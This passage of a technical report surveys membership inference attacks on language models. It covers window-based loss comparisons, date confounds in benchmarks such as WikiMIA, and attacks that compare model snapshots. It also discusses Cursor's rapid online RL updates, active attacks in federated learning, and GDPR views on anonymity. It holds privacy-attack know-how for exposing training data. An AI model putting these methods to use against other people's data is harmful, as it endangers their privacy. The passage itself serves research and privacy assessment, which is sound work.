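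The largest falls in loss came from vocabulary common throughout the subject, and they occurred about equally often in members and non-members. The window-based attack therefore compares the two models over many short runs of tokens and counts how often the fine-tuned model has the lower loss, so that a few large falls can't dominate the result. Across eleven datasets, it identified an average of 14.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier attack.

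### When an attack detects the date or the topic

Many published results on language models are wrong because the members and non-members differ in ways other than membership. Researchers often don't know exactly what a model trained on, so they take members from before its training cutoff and non-members from after it. An attack can then succeed by recognising old text.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built classifiers that predict membership without using the model. These classifiers beat the best published attack on all eight datasets they tried. One dataset was WikiMIA, where the members are Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and the non-members are from after 2023. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best published attack identified 43.2% of WikiMIA's members, while a classifier that only counted words identified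 94.7% and one that only looked for dates in the text identified 52.3%.

A shorter gap between the dates helps but doesn't solve the problem. Scientific papers from March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a marker used in submissions to a conference with a March deadline. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports the same flaw, severe differences between members and non-members, in most of the newer text and image benchmarks it covers.

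Before-and-after comparisons are especially prone to this error, because an update usually contains newer data than the attacker's comparison samples. Suppose a newspaper suspects that an operator trained on its articles from last month. The new snapshot has a much lower loss on them than the old one did, while the loss on the newspaper's articles from five years ago has hardly changed. The same pattern could appear even if none of the articles were in the training data, because the new snapshot may have trained on other newspapers' coverage of the same events.

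Subtracting the old snapshot's loss doesn't correct for this. It removes whatever made an article easy or hard for both snapshots, but not the effect of what the model learned about last month's news during the update.

Banaei and colleagues measured this error using inserted documents that were mostly scientific papers. On papers that neither model had trained on, the new model's average loss per token was 0.042 lower than the original's. Inserting a paper lowered its loss by only a further 0.023. Testing more documents doesn't help, because the shift affects all of them. When the researchers compared 13 papers that weren't in the training data with StackExchange posts, the test gave a false positive more than 99.9% of the time.

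To avoid this, the members and non-members need to come from the same source and period, and the split between them should be random. The OLMo experiment splits them by coin flip. Wang and colleagues use the shuffling that developers often do before training. Texts the model trained on before a given checkpoint are then members, those it trained on later are non-members, and the two groups don't otherwise differ systematically. As a check, they trained classifiers to tell the groups apart from the text alone, and none did better than chance.

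The same idea works for testing an update attack. Given two checkpoints from a training run on shuffled data, the texts used between them are the update set, and the texts used after the second checkpoint are the non-members.

An outsider can't shuffle the operator's data but can sometimes prepare non-members in advance. For example, a publisher could write articles in similar pairs, publish one from each pair at random and keep the other private. Finding suitable non-members is much harder for an article that is already in print. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that without properly sampled non-members, nobody can tell how well any attack works in practice.

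### What versioned services return

OpenAI keeps many dated snapshots available side by side. Its shutdown schedule lists April 1, 2027 as the last day for "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13", more than 16 months after the date in the model's name. Customers' fine-tuned versions follow the same schedule as their base models. Fu and colleagues also mention H2O MLOps, a platform on which companies can run several versions of their own models at once.

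OpenAI also replaces some models without changing the name. The name "chat-latest" points to the current ChatGPT model, which OpenAI updated on November 24, 2026 and plans to keep updating regularly, according to its *Changelog*. To compare these versions, an attacker has to save answers before each update.

Months of changes, rather than one small update, may separate two dated snapshots of a model. The OLMo results suggest that a comparison across so much training reveals little about a text that appeared in it once. Outsiders also usually don't know whether the later model continues from the earlier one, or what data the provider added.

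A further obstacle is that most of these attacks need the probability of each token in a text that the attacker supplies. OpenAI's interface can return log-probabilities for text that the model writes, but the model may never write the attacker's text. With GPT-5.2, even these log-probabilities are available only when reasoning is switched off. The attack that Fu and colleagues ran on Llama 3 also needs the probabilities of the supplied text, because it uses them to calculate perplexity.

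Companies that run open models themselves may reveal more information. Chen and colleagues, who designed the window-based attack, point out that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, has a setting that returns these probabilities for the user's input. Anyone who can download a model's weights can also calculate these probabilities.

### Products that retrain every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains some of its models on users' reactions and releases new versions unusually often. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reported that releasing a new checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours, whereas most other providers released a new model every few months.

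The training rewards suggestions that users accept and penalises those they reject. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues describe, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. The model therefore maximises its expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reported that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.

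This is close to the loop described at the start of the report. A user can accept or reject suggestions, wait a few hours, and see whether the product behaves differently. The simulated votes on the invented "wag" showed that feedback can be both training data and a test of whether the operator used it. Neither of Cursor's posts mentions differential privacy.

Updates can be large even when releases are frequent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that the feedback is noisy, so they need large batches to make progress. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours. Even if only one in a thousand went into training, each interaction would be one of about 33,000. An attacker would also have to guess someone else's private code before testing for it. Neither post describes a way for users to return to earlier checkpoints.

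An attacker could more plausibly learn whether Cursor trained on their own repeated, unusual feedback than whether it trained on another programmer's. Cursor tests each Composer checkpoint before release, but those tests check for a general loss of quality and would probably miss a change that affects only a few unusual inputs.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends out the current parameters, the participants train on their own data, and the server averages the changes they send back. Every participant therefore receives the full model each round and contributes to the next version. Participants also use the same data in many rounds, so evidence about a sample can accumulate.

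Milad Nasr, Reza Shokri and Amir Houmansadr described passive and active attacks on federated learning in 2019. A passive attacker follows the rules and records how each round's model responds to the candidate sample. An active attacker also adjusts their update before sending it back, to raise the model's loss on the candidate. If another participant has that sample, their training sharply lowers the loss again in the next round; otherwise, the loss tends to stay high.

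The experiments on poisoning didn't cover alternating training and probing to expose someone else's sample. In the 2019 tests, this technique raised a participant's accuracy by a few percentage points over watching alone. A malicious server has a further advantage if it can read each participant's update before averaging, because it can tell whose data contained the sample.

These attackers have the model's parameters at every round, so the results don't carry over to a customer who sees only a chatbot's replies. The results apply more directly to a group of hospitals or banks that train a model together, where a few participants take part in every round. With thousands of participants, each participant's data has much less effect on the average.

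### Documented attacks and data-protection rules

There appears to be no documented case of anyone identifying other people's training samples by comparing successive versions of a live commercial service. The closest example in the earlier sections is the attack that found GitHub Copilot's training cutoff, but it exploited an output filter and didn't compare versions. The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because an outsider who tried this would usually have no way to check the answers, and someone who succeeded might not publish.

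Under the GDPR, whether data counts as anonymous depends on the means that anyone is "reasonably likely" to use to identify a person, including singling them out from a group. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board lists membership inference among the attacks that a developer should test for before treating a model as anonymous. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office describes membership inference as a way for a model to reveal personal data. Neither regulator sets a numerical limit on how often an attack may succeed.

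Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* that the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate fits this legal standard, because it measures how many people an attacker could identify with confidence. By the same reasoning, an operator who leaves old model versions online should test attacks that use them, since comparing two public versions takes little effort.

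Running LiRA on every new version would take too much compute for most operators. Dodd and colleagues propose estimating LiRA's success from the model's losses on its training data and on held-out test data, which the operator already has. For image classifiers, they use the share of non-members that the plain loss test can confidently rule out. This predicted LiRA's true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. For five GPT-2 models, the loss test's AUC predicted LiRA's true-positive rate to within about 1.8 points.

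An operator could feasibly do this after every update, but the estimate covers an attacker who has only the latest version of the model. Experiments by Jagielski and colleagues showed that having the previous version as well can make an attack much more accurate.
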